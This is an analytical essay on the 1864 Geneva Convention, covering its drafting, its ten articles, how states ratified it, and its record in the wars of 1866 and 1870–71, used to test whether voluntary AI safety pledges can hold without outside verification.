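# The 1864 Geneva Convention as a Precedent for Voluntary AI Safety Commitments

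## What the 1864 Convention required and why it is compared with AI pledges

The Geneva Convention of 1864 is a ten-article treaty on the treatment of wounded soldiers, and of the people who care for them, in war on land. Twelve European states signed it in Geneva on 22 August 1864, and it came into force the following June. François Bugnion (2012), in *Birth of an idea*, calls it the first treaty that states adopted in peacetime to protect the victims of future wars. He dates modern international humanitarian law, which limits what armies may do, from its signature. New versions replaced it in 1906, 1929 and 1949. South Korea, the last state still bound by the original, moved to the 1949 text in 1966.

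The 1864 Convention named nobody to check whether armies obeyed it and set no punishment for those that did not. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made public safety promises that no law required. It is unclear whether such promises can hold when nobody outside the company checks them. The Convention is compared with them because it looks, at first sight, like a case where something similar worked.

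### From Solferino to the conference of 1864

On 24 June 1859 a French and Piedmontese army fought an Austrian one near Solferino, in northern Italy. Together they numbered over 300,000 men, and neither command had expected a battle that day. Fifteen hours of fighting left 6,000 dead and nearly 40,000 wounded. The French army had four veterinary surgeons for every 1,000 horses but only one doctor for every 1,000 men. Its quartermaster-general reported that it took six days to clear 10,212 wounded from the field.

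Henry Dunant, a Geneva businessman, had come to Italy to lobby Napoleon III about an indebted company in Algeria, but spent three days nursing the wounded in the nearby town of Castiglione. His book about the experience, *A Memory of Solferino* (1862), ended by proposing that countries organise volunteer relief societies in peacetime, and that governments agree on an international principle, in a convention "inviolate in character", as the basis for those societies.

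The treaty was proposed because armies had no shared sign to protect medical staff. Stretcher-bearers who went out during the fighting risked enemy fire, so the wounded lay where they were until it stopped. Surgeons worked far behind the lines for the same reason. In a retreat they had to abandon their patients or be captured with them, and in 1859 the French and their allies locked captured Austrian doctors in a fortress in Milan while their own medical services could not cope. By contrast, eighteenth-century generals commonly agreed before a battle where the medical posts stood, and then left them alone. A German doctor later counted 291 treaties of this kind, the most recent from 1800. The custom lapsed around the French Revolution, and according to Bugnion the founders of the Red Cross had never heard of it. Each of those agreements was between two particular enemies, whereas Dunant wanted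 a permanent rule that would apply in future wars, whoever fought them.

Gustave Moynier, a lawyer who chaired a charity called the Geneva Public Welfare Society, turned the ideas in Dunant's book into a plan. In February 1863 the Society appointed Dunant, Moynier, General Guillaume-Henri Dufour, and the doctors Louis Appia and Théodore Maunoir to draft a memorandum on those ideas. At their first meeting the five men went well beyond their brief and declared themselves a permanent international committee. This was the Geneva Committee, which later became the International Committee of the Red Cross.

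Most of the Committee did not at first want a treaty. Dunant seems to have been alone in pressing for legal protection on the battlefield, and his colleagues left the subject out of the papers for the conference they called for October 1863. Dunant put it back by printing a circular in Berlin in the Committee's name, without asking them. Moynier told him, "We thought you were asking the impossible."

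They had misjudged the governments. Fourteen sent delegates in October, many of them military doctors. When Johan-Christian Basting, a Dutch army doctor, insisted on debating neutrality for the medical services, it proved to be the subject that interested the delegates most. They knew how many doctors and stretcher-bearers died in battle, to no one's benefit. The conference recommended that governments recognise this neutrality, and the Swiss government, with French diplomatic support, invited states to turn the recommendation into law.

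Sixteen states sent representatives to the diplomatic conference of 8 to 22 August 1864. Moynier and Dufour had written the draft, and the delegates adopted it without major changes. The only serious dispute concerned volunteer nurses, whom the French delegates had no authority to mention in a treaty. The conference settled it by leaving the volunteers out of the text and treating them as part of the army's medical corps, since they would serve under military discipline. Otherwise, the Swiss delegates reported to their government, "Everyone was in agreement." The official United States text, the *Convention for the Amelioration of the Condition of the Wounded*, lists the twelve states that signed on the last day, including Denmark and Prussia, which had gone to war with each other that February.

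States rarely agree this easily, and that should affect how much weight the precedent is given. An army gains very little by shooting surgeons, and the signatories' own medical officers already regarded the practice as wasteful.

### The ten articles

Articles 1 to 4 of the *Geneva Convention, 1864* establish neutrality, meaning protection from attack and capture. Article 1 gives this status to military hospitals and "ambulances", which at the time meant mobile field hospitals, as long as they hold sick or wounded people and no military force holds them. Article 2 extends it to the staff, including administrators, transport crews and chaplains, but only while they are on duty and there are still wounded to bring in or help. Article 3 allows the staff of a hospital overrun by the enemy to carry on working or rejoin their own army, in which case the occupying force must deliver them to their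 own side's outposts. Under this rule, the Austrian doctors of 1859 would not have gone to the Milan fortress. Under Article 4, a field hospital keeps its equipment, but the staff of a fixed military hospital may take away only their personal belongings.

Under Article 5, local civilians who help the wounded "shall be respected and shall remain free", and generals must tell them so. The article also contains the closest thing in the treaty to an incentive. Caring for a wounded soldier at home protects the house, exempts the householder from having troops billeted on him, and reduces his share of any levy the occupying army imposes.

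Article 6 contains the Convention's best-known principle, that armies must collect and care for the wounded and sick "to whatever nation they may belong". The captor must send home soldiers who recover but can no longer serve, and may send home the others on condition that they do not fight again in the same war. A commander may also hand back enemy wounded right after an engagement, if circumstances allow and both sides agree.

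Article 7 creates a common sign, a red cross on a white ground, for hospital flags and staff armlets. The flag must fly beside the national one, and the military authorities control who gets an armlet. The sign showed gunners what to spare. It also made some violations easy to see, a side effect that matters for the comparison with AI. When a shell hit a hospital under that flag, the people inside knew that something had gone wrong, even if they could not tell whether the gunner had meant it.

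The remaining articles are about procedure. Article 8 leaves the details of execution to the commanders-in-chief, who must follow their governments' instructions and the general principles of the treaty. Article 9 opens the Convention to accession, meaning that other states can join after it has been concluded. Article 10 requires the states that signed the Convention to ratify it, or formally confirm that it binds them, within four months.

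On its face, the Convention bound a state through a deliberate written act, as Articles 9 and 10 show. This conflicts with one description of the Convention as a system that rested on implied consent, which is agreement that others infer from a party's conduct without any signature or declaration.

### What the text leaves out

The Convention creates no monitoring body, meaning an institution with authority to find out whether the parties keep an agreement. It also doesn't provide for verification, which means checking a party's claims against evidence that the party does not control. Article 8 makes commanders responsible for applying the rules that their own armies might break. No article sets a penalty for states or individual soldiers.

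The 1864 Convention has no reciprocity clause, which would let one side stop keeping a rule if the other side stopped. Its only mutual condition is in Article 6, which requires both parties to agree to the immediate handover of wounded men. Article 1 withdraws protection from a hospital that troops have occupied, but that depends on how one side uses its own building. None of the ten articles releases an army from its duties because the enemy has broken them. The articles also don't forbid reprisals, which are otherwise unlawful acts that one side uses to make the other stop its violations. Nor is there a general participation clause, under which the rules would stop binding if any party to the war were outside the treaty.

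Some of these omissions reflect what the founders expected. Bugnion writes that they believed states would "feel honour bound" to comply, and two documents from 1864 show that the Committee's members planned to disperse once the treaty existed. He regards this as an illusion and thinks the design lacked a central body, by which he means one that would look after the relief movement and its principles rather than inspect armies. The Committee had tried something closer to inspection in March 1864, when it decided to send one delegate to each side of the war between Denmark and the German powers, partly to examine how far the armies were applying, or could apply, the resolutions of the previous October. The Convention, signed five months later, did not appoint anyone to examine how far armies were applying its terms.

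The drafters may have left out a reciprocity clause on principle. In *Why Reciprocity Refuses to Die* (Lieber Institute, 2025), the political scientist Bryan Peeler argues that the founders of the Red Cross feared the law would lose its moral purpose if a wounded man's safety depended on how his own army behaved. His short essay cites no document for this, so it is better read as his interpretation than as a record of what the drafters decided. The Lieber Code of 1863, one of the first written codes of the laws of war, reflected the opposite view, justifying restraint by the benefit both sides could expect from it.

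Peeler also takes a distinction from Robert Keohane, a scholar of international relations. In specific reciprocity, each side complies because the other does, move for move. Diffuse reciprocity is a looser expectation that good conduct will earn respect or restraint over time, possibly from third parties. The definition above describes specific reciprocity. Diffuse reciprocity is hard to test against a historical record because almost any compliance could count as an instance of it, including compliance for the sake of reputation.

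### The argument for a precedent

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level of the time. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) instead uses "frontier model" for any model trained with large-scale computing power. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a company that no law obliges it to make or keep. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed one such commitment at the White House on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, 2026). President Trump called it "morally binding". The accord fits on one page and states no consequences for a company that ignores it, according to *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (The News International, 2026). It does call for work with outside auditors, a provision with no counterpart in the Geneva text. A newer set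 of promises, the Dumfries House Principles, followed in December, with signatories including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*).

No published author appears to have argued that the record of the 1864 Convention shows voluntary AI safety commitments can hold without outside verification, though several have come close. Chavali, Johnson and Denning call for a "Geneva Convention for AI", meaning global principles and cross-border rules. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wanted a digital Geneva Convention, but MIT Technology Review's *Do We Need a Digital Geneva Convention?* shows that he modeled it on the 1949 treaty and was concerned with cyberattacks. ICT4Peace's *New Report Finds Emerging AI Safety Convergence* (2026) announced a July 2026 meeting in Geneva to consider whether humanitarian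 law, arms control and the landmine ban hold lessons for extreme AI risks. The proposal under discussion was a compact that would build on what governments were already doing.

Writers who study voluntary or weakly enforced arrangements have used other historical precedents. *Voluntary Industry Initiatives in Frontier AI Governance* (Simpson, Ortega and Trager, 2025) examines aviation and nuclear power and finds that industry consortia were key to improving safety in both. *Governing dual-use technologies* (2024) examines international security agreements and argues firmly against relying on trust alone. It cites the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal verification protocol, and concludes that this absence allowed states to break the rules. Anyone who offers the 1864 Geneva Convention as a hopeful precedent has to explain why it should count for more than the Biological Weapons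 Convention.

The argument for Geneva is therefore a reconstruction, and it belongs to nobody in particular. It needs four premises:

1. The states that joined the 1864 Convention bound themselves without an inspector.
2. They mostly complied.
3. Reciprocity was the reason they complied.
4. Frontier AI developers are in a relevantly similar position.

From these it would follow that safety pledges by AI developers can hold without outside verification. The sections below test the premises in turn.

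The text of the ten articles supports the claim about inspectors. Whether states mostly complied depends on what armies did in particular wars, which the text does not record. The claim about reciprocity is hard to establish because an army that spares a hospital may be returning a favour, guarding its reputation, or passing up a target of no military value. These motives have very different implications for AI companies. If states kept the Convention mainly because it required little sacrifice, the precedent supports only promises that are easy to keep, which would not include a pledge to delay a profitable model. If they kept it because their enemies did, a company would need some way of knowing whether its rivals were keeping their promises too, and training runs have no visible marker like a hospital's flag.

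## How states bound themselves, 1864–1907

The claim that the Convention rested on implied consent goes back to George B. Davis, an American army lawyer who published "The Geneva Convention of 1906" in the *American Journal of International Law* in 1907. According to an encyclopedia article that quotes him, the 1864 Convention took its binding force from "the implied consent of the states which accepted and applied" it in their military operations.

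If this were true of the ten articles, the Convention would be a case of states keeping rules they had never formally promised to keep. But the quotation doesn't quite fit the encyclopedia's use of it, because "them" is plural and a sentence about one convention has nothing plural for it to refer to. Davis was probably writing about a set of rules, perhaps the customs that armies followed before 1864 or the Additional Articles of 1868, a supplement to the Convention that no state ever ratified.

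Davis probably did not mean the ten articles themselves. He was Judge Advocate General, the US Army's chief lawyer, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *The Geneva Convention of 1906* (1916) lists him among the four American delegates to the conference that rewrote the Convention. So he must have known that his government had formally joined the original treaty in 1882. The Additional Articles fit his words better, but this is an inference from one awkward quotation, and only the rest of his article could confirm it.

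Whatever Davis meant, the phrase does not distinguish three things that need different evidence. A government consents formally when it ratifies a treaty or accedes to it in writing. It accepts a rule through conduct, or by implied consent, when it follows the rule without having done either. A government may also join late because it has seen others comply, which is still formal consent in law, but with a particular motive.

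### Formal consent

Proof of formal consent requires a dated document in which a government declares that the treaty binds it. The fullest official collection of these documents for the early years comes from the US government. In May 1881 the US Senate asked for a translation of the Convention and for the "forms of ratification employed by the several governments". That December President Arthur sent the Senate nine ratifications and seventeen accessions in *Message from the President of the United States*. A summary list in the same file adds Saxony, Russia and the papal government. The table gives the dates from that file and the date of the later American accession.

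| Date | State | Act |
|---|---|---|
| 22 August 1864 | Twelve states | Signature |
| 22 September 1864 | France | Ratification |
| 1 October to 16 December 1864 | Switzerland, Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy, Spain, Denmark, Baden | Ratification |
| 13 December 1864 | Sweden and Norway | Accession |
| 4 January 1865 | Prussia | Ratification |
| January 1865 | Greece | Accession |
| 18 February 1865 | Great Britain | Accession |
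| 9 March 1865 | Mecklenburg-Schwerin | Accession |
| 5 July 1865 | Ottoman Empire | Accession |
| 2, 22 and 30 June 1866 | Württemberg, Hesse, Bavaria | Accession |
| 21 July 1866 | Austria | Accession |
| 1866 to 1868 | Saxony, Russia, the papal government | Accession |
| 1874 to 1876 | Persia, El Salvador, Montenegro, Serbia | Accession |
| 1879 to 1880 | Bolivia, Chile, Argentina, Peru | Accession |
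| 1882 | United States | Accession |

The printed file gives the date of Prussia's ratification as 4 January 1864, seven months before the Convention existed. The year must be 1865, which also agrees with the document's reference to the fifth year of King William's reign.

States acceded to the convention by correspondence. The Swiss government sent the text with an invitation, and the invited government replied with a written declaration. In the later cases, the Swiss then accepted the declaration on behalf of all the parties. Bolivia's envoy made his country's declaration in Paris on 16 October 1879, and the Swiss accepted it five days later.

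The commitments in these documents are explicit. The king of Denmark promised "with Our Royal Word" to observe the Convention "in all its words and points". The king of Prussia promised not to infringe it or allow others to do so.

Württemberg and Hesse provide the best evidence that governments at the time took the formalities seriously. Their delegates signed the convention at Geneva, but neither government ratified it, because of what they called difficulties of form. In June 1865 they had the other signatories record that they kept the right to join later. They joined a year afterwards under Article 9, as if they had not attended the conference. Neither would have needed to do so if participation and general goodwill had been enough to bind a state.

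Some governments attached conditions. Baden, Hesse and Mecklenburg-Schwerin reserved their obligations to the German Confederation, the league of German states to which they belonged. Switzerland promised to observe the treaty at all times, as far as it was able. None of the instruments in Arthur's file makes the promise depend on how the enemy behaves. Like the treaty's ten articles, they include no right to stop complying if the other side stops. So if reciprocity led armies to comply, it did so outside the terms on which their governments had joined.

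The final number of parties is uncertain. The *Geneva Convention, 1864* entry gives 72. Another list, which gives a year for each state, has only 56, and some of its details are unreliable. It dates Mecklenburg-Schwerin's accession to 1895, thirty years after the date on the duchy's own declaration. Compilers may also have differed over how to count states that merged or broke up. Either figure would cover most of the governments that Europeans of the period recognised as sovereign. James Brown Scott, who wrote the preface to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's edition, thought that nearly every sovereign state had acceded and that this had made the Convention "undoubted international law". He attributed the treaty's legal force to the accessions, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it came from conduct.

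### Joining late

The United States acceded to the Convention eighteen years after the first signatures. Many governments may have waited to see whether the Convention worked, but the dates alone can't establish this. Establishing it would require evidence that a government held back at first, received reports of how other armies had behaved, and changed its mind because of them.

The earliest members cannot have joined for this reason, because they had no compliance to observe. At least fifteen states had bound themselves before the war of 1866, the Convention's first major test. The Greek foreign minister gave a different reason in January 1865. He was convinced that a unanimous agreement among European states would do much to relieve the suffering war causes. He was counting on wide membership and assumed that members would keep their word.

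A second group of states joined around the time of the 1866 war, in which Prussia and Italy fought Austria and its German allies. Segesser (2020), in *Plus pragmatique que visionnaire*, writes that Austria, Bavaria, Hesse, Russia and Portugal decided to join mainly because of the experience of that war, "or rather" in its context. The qualification is right, because Hesse and Bavaria can have learned very little from the war before they joined. Hesse acceded on 22 June and Bavaria on 30 June, when the fighting had only just begun and before the decisive battle at Sadowa on 3 July. Hesse had also reserved its place a year earlier.

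Austria is a better candidate, since it acceded eighteen days after its defeat at Sadowa and could by then have known how the Prussians were treating its wounded. But Austrian medical staff had abandoned many of those men as the army retreated, and Prussian doctors now had charge of them. Austria therefore had a strong interest in the treaty however the Prussians had behaved so far, and its declaration gives no reason for acceding.

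Other states also joined shortly before or during wars. Montenegro joined in November 1875 and Serbia in March 1876, and both went to war with the Ottoman Empire that summer. Bolivia, Chile and Peru all joined between October 1879 and April 1880, while Chile was fighting the other two. Governments seem to have become interested in protecting the wounded when they expected their own soldiers to be among them. This motive is fairly close to reciprocity, because a state that wants an enemy to respect its hospitals has good reason to offer the same, but it does not require any state to have seen another comply. In most of these cases, the parties made their commitments before they could know whether the others would keep theirs.

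The United States was the last major power to join, and its stated reason for joining was again that other states had done so. In a December 1881 letter, Secretary of State James Blaine described the Convention as so humane and so universal that "nearly all the civilized Powers" had adopted it. Blaine did not discuss in the letter how armies had behaved under the Convention, although several wars had been fought since it was signed.

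### Acceptance through conduct and the Additional Articles of 1868

Acceptance through conduct is the hardest to prove. The state must have followed the rule without being formally obliged to, preferably at a time when breaking it would have helped it. The fact that a hospital was not shelled is weak evidence by itself, so there should also be some sign that the state's officers thought the rule applied to them, such as orders that cite it or protests when the enemy broke it.

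The most promising case is the Additional Articles. Delegates from fourteen governments signed these fifteen articles at a second Geneva conference on 20 October 1868, subject to their governments' approval. The first five revised the rules for war on land. They required medical staff overrun by the enemy to go on treating their patients, and allowed the enemy commander to delay their departure briefly. The 1864 text had let captors decide whether to send home recovered prisoners who were still fit to fight. The new articles made this compulsory, except for officers whose detention might affect the outcome of the war. Another article replaced the exemption from billeting for civilians who took in wounded men with a weaker promise that the army would take their charity into account "in an equitable manner".

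Articles 6 to 14 extended the Convention to war at sea and, unlike the 1864 text, provided for verification. A warship that stopped a merchant vessel carrying wounded men could put an officer on board to "verify the good faith of the operation", and the belligerents could check the right to fly the red cross flag by whatever means they thought necessary. They could also visit the hospital ships of aid societies, order them away or detain them. The articles created no monitoring body, so the enemy did the checking.

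Article 14 also allowed a belligerent to suspend the Convention towards an enemy if it had a strong presumption that the enemy was misusing neutrality. The suspension applied "until proof to the contrary", and could last for the rest of the war if the presumption became a certainty. The 1864 text had no reciprocity clause of this kind. This one was harsh, because the accused had to clear itself and the accuser was the only judge. The delegates probably wanted these powers at sea because a ship can hide much more than a field hospital can, and nobody can tell from a distance whether it is carrying troops, messages or contraband under the same flag as the wounded.

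According to lagen.nu's *Additional Articles to the 1864 Geneva Convention, 1868*, an entry in a Swedish legal database, no state ratified the articles and they never came into force. Yet the Swiss government reported on 22 July 1870 that every state in the original Convention except Spain and the papal government had "adhered" to them. Russia also agreed, but wanted an addition to Article 14 to prevent abuse of the flag. Most likely, governments had told the Swiss they approved but had not completed the formal step that would have bound them. The Swiss expected final adoption to take some time.

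France had declared war on Prussia three days before that report. Without waiting for the missing declarations, the Swiss government proposed that France and the Prussian-led North German Confederation recognise the Convention and the Additional Articles for the length of the war. It called this a *modus vivendi*, a temporary working arrangement. Both governments "readily acceded", according to the summary in Arthur's file.

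The agreement of 1870 was informal but express. A neutral government put a specific text to each side, and each accepted it at the start of the war, so their consent did not have to be inferred from what their armies later did. The arrangement was temporary and lacked only ratification. Segesser adds that the belligerents then applied the articles, but he says so in passing and gives no examples, so his remark does not show how well they applied them. The wider record of the war is a better guide to the conduct of the two armies.

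The evidence is less clear for the war between Spain and the United States in 1898. lagen.nu states that the two countries agreed to observe the Additional Articles, and Segesser writes that they applied them. Neither source explains who proposed the agreement or how the two governments made it. Neither country had signed in 1868, and Spain had still not accepted the articles in 1870, so they must have made a new decision. If they did so through diplomatic notes, as in 1870, then 1898 is another express agreement for a single war. If the two navies simply behaved as the articles required, it would be a real case of implied consent. The word "agreed" in lagen.nu suggests an express agreement.

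Both episodes weaken the claim that states followed these rules through conduct alone. They show that two governments could quickly accept an unratified text when a neutral party asked both at once. Each could then expect the other to work from the same rules, at least on paper.

### The treaty of 1906

The Hague Peace Conference of 1899 used the Additional Articles as the basis for a proper convention on war at sea. It also recommended that Switzerland call a conference to revise the 1864 text. The revision conference produced the treaty that Davis helped to negotiate.

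The 1906 treaty was much more precise about consent than the one it replaced. Each state had to deposit its ratification at Berne, and the Swiss sent a certified record to all the others. The treaty took effect for that state six months after the deposit. A state that had neither attended the conference nor signed the 1864 Convention could ask to join, but any existing party had a year to object. A party could leave on one year's notice.

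The formalities also revealed what governments were unwilling to promise, which their conduct could not have shown until a case arose. Britain, Japan and China made reservations to Article 28, which committed states to punish the ill-treatment of wounded soldiers and misuse of the red cross, or at least to ask their legislatures for the necessary laws. The Chinese delegate explained that his government was revising its legal code. Japan dropped its reservation when it ratified in 1908, and Britain withdrew its reservation in July 1914.

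The United States and Russia ratified the 1906 Convention on 9 February 1907 and Germany in May, but France waited until July 1913. The 1864 Convention stayed in force between parties that had not both ratified the new one, so its ten articles governed relations between France and Germany until January 1914. Article 24 of the 1906 Convention also contained a general participation clause, under which the treaty ceased to bind any of the belligerents in a war if one of them was not a party to it.

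## How the Convention was kept and broken in war, 1866–1905

Most of the evidence about how armies behaved under the Convention comes from one conflict, the Franco-German war of 1870–71. Moynier, in *La Convention de Genève pendant la guerre franco-allemande* (1873), drew on published accounts from both countries and on interviews with eyewitnesses. He was not a neutral judge, since he had helped to draft the treaty and was by then president of the Geneva Committee. He named few of his sources, which made his claims hard to check. But he reported a good deal that was awkward for his cause, which makes him easier to believe.

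### 1866: Prussia's one-sided promise

When Prussia and Austria went to war in June 1866, Prussia had ratified the Convention but Austria had not joined. The Prussian high command declared that it would comply anyway. According to Segesser, Austria gave no matching assurance. On the face of it, this is good evidence that compliance did not depend on reciprocity, because Prussia promised to spare Austrian doctors while Austria remained free to capture Prussian ones.

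In practice, keeping the promise required very little of Prussia. Austrian medical staff retreated with their army and left the wounded behind, so the Prussians seldom had to decide whether to release a captured Austrian surgeon. Prussian medical units and the relief societies that travelled with them worked largely unhindered. They treated both Austrian and Prussian wounded, though they could not save them all.

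Caring for enemy wounded was a burden. *The Wounded Pour into Dresden*, from German History in Documents and Images, describes how casualties and prisoners stretched the transport and hospitals of Prussian-occupied Saxony to the limit after the battle of Sadowa (Königgrätz). So Prussia kept at least one burdensome rule without any assurance from Austria. But Prussia was winning, it controlled the ground, and few outsiders were there to watch. The war did not show whether Prussia would have kept sparing Austrian doctors if the Austrians had started seizing Prussian ones.

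Austria joined on 21 July, when many of its wounded were already in Prussian hands. Under the Convention, its doctors might have stayed with them. Moynier later explained that the treaty made medical staff neutral so that they would not have to flee from an advancing enemy. The following January, the Austrian army doctors' professional paper, *Der Militärarzt*, published the terms (*Terms of the Geneva Convention* reproduces the article).

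### 1870–71: both sides under the treaty

Shortly before the next war, Moynier published a forecast, quoted by Segesser, that armies would generally observe the Convention. He thought wars between whole peoples were becoming less likely because old hatreds had cooled. He also expected sovereigns to order their generals to respect the treaty, even in a defensive war. He knew its penalties were weak, but he trusted governments to write punishments into their own military law.

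France declared war on Prussia in July 1870. Aspects of History's *The Franco-Prussian War & the Road to the Great War* calls the war the first major conflict in which the combatants had signed the Convention. Bordwell's *The Law of War between Belligerents* (1908) notes that all of them were parties. They had also agreed to apply the Additional Articles.

#### The French threat

Within six weeks the French government was threatening to leave the Convention. On 1 September the foreign minister told the Senate that the Prussian army had used the red cross to cover its supplies and even its ammunition wagons, and that officers escorting the German army's treasury were wearing the armband. Berlin officially denied both charges. On 2 September the Geneva Committee noted in its minutes a warning from the French foreign ministry that France would "officially renounce the Geneva Convention" unless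 the Prussians changed their conduct.

This was the plainest statement of reciprocity in the war. France said it would keep the rules only if Prussia did, although nothing in the ten articles released one side because the other had broken them. But the threat is little evidence of whether reciprocity worked, because the government that made it fell two days later, after the defeat at Sedan. The republic that replaced it did not carry out the threat, and in December its war minister, Léon Gambetta, issued a decree to stop French citizens from misusing the armband.

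The Geneva Committee also had reason to doubt the ministry's account. On 12 September it recorded that members of the French relief society's central committee in Paris generally praised how the Germans were observing the Convention and blamed the "few isolated violations" on the unavoidable accidents of war. The members had some reason to be tactful, since French volunteers working behind German lines needed German cooperation. But they were also patriots with no wish to flatter the invader, and they were closer to the hospitals than the ministry was.

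#### Accusations that nobody could settle

Both governments kept publishing charges against each other. In January 1871 Bismarck sent out a note listing cruelties by Algerian troops in the French army, and Bordwell finds the reply by the French diplomat Count Chaudordy unsatisfactory. On 25 January Chaudordy repeated the story of the ammunition wagons, months after Berlin had denied it. That year a Berlin publisher issued *Les Violations de la Convention de Genève par les Français en 1870-1871*, a 39-page collection of dispatches and reports in French. The German central relief committee sent it to every subscriber of the Geneva Committee's bulletin, according to a notice in the bulletin.

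The fighting at Bazeilles, a small town near Sedan, shows how inaccurate such stories could be. Newspapers abroad reported atrocities by Bavarian troops, and there was outrage in Paris and Berlin. Investigators later found that 39 civilians had been killed or wounded, compared with 2,600 soldiers killed on each side, according to *A predisposition to brutality?* (2019), a study of German conduct in the war. The Bavarians had in fact shot some soldiers who were trying to surrender. Still, a government that based its own compliance on what it read about the enemy would often have been responding to rumour. *The role of Gustave Moynier in the founding of the Institute* (1994) similarly argues that violations undermine the Convention whether they are real or imagined, and that the press and governments rarely miss a chance to exaggerate them.

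#### Ignorance of the rules

Moynier blamed most violations on ignorance. At the start of the Franco-Prussian War, the relief committee in Berlin printed 80,000 copies of the Convention in two languages, with a short explanation, and distributed them in the German army. The French army did nothing comparable, and French writers admitted that its doctors, supply officers and even generals did not know the treaty. Two years earlier, the delegates who drafted the Additional Articles had considered requiring governments to teach soldiers the rules, but thought the duty too obvious to write down.

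Hardly anyone in the French medical service wore the armband when the 1870 campaign opened. Some army doctors apparently thought it cowardly to shelter behind a "safety armband", though Moynier put more of the blame on negligent authorities. Without the armband, a German soldier might shoot a French surgeon without knowing he was one, and the surgeon's comrades might well not believe it was a mistake. Moynier describes how honest mistakes led to recriminations and then to reprisals, which provoked further reprisals. Retaliation can support a rule only if each side can tell a deliberate breach from an accident, and in this war they often couldn't.

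Ignorance of the Convention could also hurt an army's own side. Before surrendering Metz, French officials moved the patients from field hospitals on the outskirts into the city's hospitals, then gathered the field hospitals' horses, wagons and stretchers in a public square. Article 4 would have let the field hospitals keep this equipment if they had still been in use. Because they were not, the Germans could lawfully take it, and they did.

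#### Misuse of the red cross

The armband was easy to make and useful to have, and Moynier lists people who wore it without any right to, including twelve-year-olds in Metz, butchers and bakers in Dole, and looters who robbed the dead while pretending to collect the wounded. A Swiss doctor reported that many *francs-tireurs*, the French irregular fighters, pulled armbands from their pockets when they had to retreat. General Bourbaki used one to get out of besieged Metz. The head of a Parisian field hospital told Moynier that he had, without scruple, given armbands to his wounded patients to help them escape. Observers also reported Prussian outposts wearing the armband, probably because German stretcher-bearers carried rifles and served alternately as soldiers.

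Householders also misused the red cross flag. Article 5 promised them relief from billeting if they cared for wounded men, so people competed for patients, and in many French towns the advancing Germans found flags along whole streets. The Germans recognized the abuse and sometimes tore the flags down, and some genuine hospitals suffered along with the false ones.

The belligerents responded by adding controls that were not in the treaty. From July 1870, German armbands needed an official stamp, and both sides came to require a signed identity card as well. The French government in besieged Paris refused to recognise any hospital with fewer than six wounded men, and the Prussian commander in Dijon set the same minimum. These measures helped only in part, because stamps wore off and soldiers did not always have time to inspect them. A Prussian general told a French surgeon, Dr Le Fort, that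 the abuse had made him suspicious of the armband.

So a visible sign showed an army where the other side claimed protection, but someone still had to check whether the claim was true.

#### Doctors, hospitals and prisoners

Moynier concluded that both armies had generally respected medical staff. He knew of murders and attempted murders of doctors and orderlies on both sides, and of arrests with no apparent excuse, but he regarded them as exceptions. Doctors from the two armies often got on well when they met.

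Shells hit hospitals mainly during sieges and bombardments, where intent was hard to establish. In Strasbourg they struck nearly all the relief society's hospitals, but the society's report did not blame the besiegers. At Beaugency in December 1870, fourteen shells hit a convent that held 150 wounded men from both armies. The German artillery general later told a local chronicler that he had been too far away to know what the building was, and had redirected his guns as soon as he found out. Looting was more common than shelling. After a fight at Monnaie, Prussian soldiers emptied the stores of a large French hospital, and German doctors joined the French in protesting.

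The rules were harder to keep where obeying them could help the enemy's army. Article 3 required an occupying army to return medical staff through its outposts. The Germans often sent French field hospitals home by long and expensive detours, because the staff had seen German positions and might describe them. Besieging armies also generally refused to let medical supplies into fortresses. The treaty did not clearly forbid this, and Moynier suspected that the besiegers feared hidden messages.

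The clearest breakdown concerned prisoners who had recovered from their wounds. Early on, the Germans followed the Additional Articles and released many French officers and soldiers who promised not to fight again during the war. Several of them went back to the army. The French public excused them, and the government deliberately ignored what they had done. The news caused great indignation in Germany, and the Germans stopped releasing prisoners on parole. The Geneva Committee asked Prussia to resume the releases, but Prussia replied that circumstances did not permit it.

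This is the best case of specific reciprocity in the war, since one side broke its part of an exchange and the other withdrew its own. Here reciprocity ended compliance instead of preserving it. Moynier noted that a released soldier's promise was guaranteed only by the good faith of both sides and was difficult to check. The rule also put the Germans at a serious military disadvantage, because they had to fight again every man who broke his word.

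### The Geneva Committee during the war

The Geneva Committee met 85 times between 18 July 1870 and the end of April 1871, far more often than usual. It spent much of its time on supplies, money and the relief agency it had set up in Basel. Compliance with the Convention also became a major concern, but Segesser finds that the Committee hardly ever took a position on violations. It usually attributed them to the circumstances of war or to people not having heard of the rules.

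The ICRC could not do much more. *The ICRC as seen through the pages of the Review, 1869–1913*, by the political scientist David Forsythe, draws on the early volumes of its bulletin and describes an organisation of between five and twelve people with no support staff and no delegates in the field. The ICRC held that it did not belong on the battlefield, and no government had given it the right to enter a hospital, question a gunner or demand a document. Many people saw violations in 1870–71, including neutral volunteers and doctors from both armies, but nobody had the authority to combine their accounts and reach a finding.

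The Committee did make some discreet appeals. Besides its request to Prussia about prisoners, it wrote to the French war minister about the missing armbands, acting on information it considered completely reliable. For a time it also printed governments' charges and denials in its bulletin without judging between them. Forsythe thinks this helped no one, and the Committee eventually stopped.

The Committee was reluctant to push governments further than they wanted to go, partly because it needed them to join the treaty, admit relief workers and support the national societies. Anyone who relies on the goodwill of the parties they are monitoring has the same problem.

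Moynier's overall verdict, in 1873, was that the Convention had emerged "victorious from the fearsome trial" and that without it there would have been far more suffering and death. Yet in 1872 he had written that the war showed "the insufficiency of a purely moral sanction", and had proposed an international tribunal. According to Legal Anthology, he had previously expected public indignation to deter violations. The two judgments are compatible, because Moynier thought that most people had kept most of the rules and that public disapproval had failed to restrain the others. His claim about lives saved is harder to accept as it stands, because he could not know how the same armies would have behaved without the treaty.

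### Later wars, 1876–1905

#### The red crescent

Serbia and Montenegro went to war with the Ottoman Empire in 1876, and Russia joined them in 1877. All four had acceded to the Convention. The Ottoman government said that its soldiers objected to the cross and that its medical services would use a red crescent. Moynier replied at first that the government could not change the sign on its own authority, but Russia agreed to respect the red crescent if the Ottomans respected the red cross.

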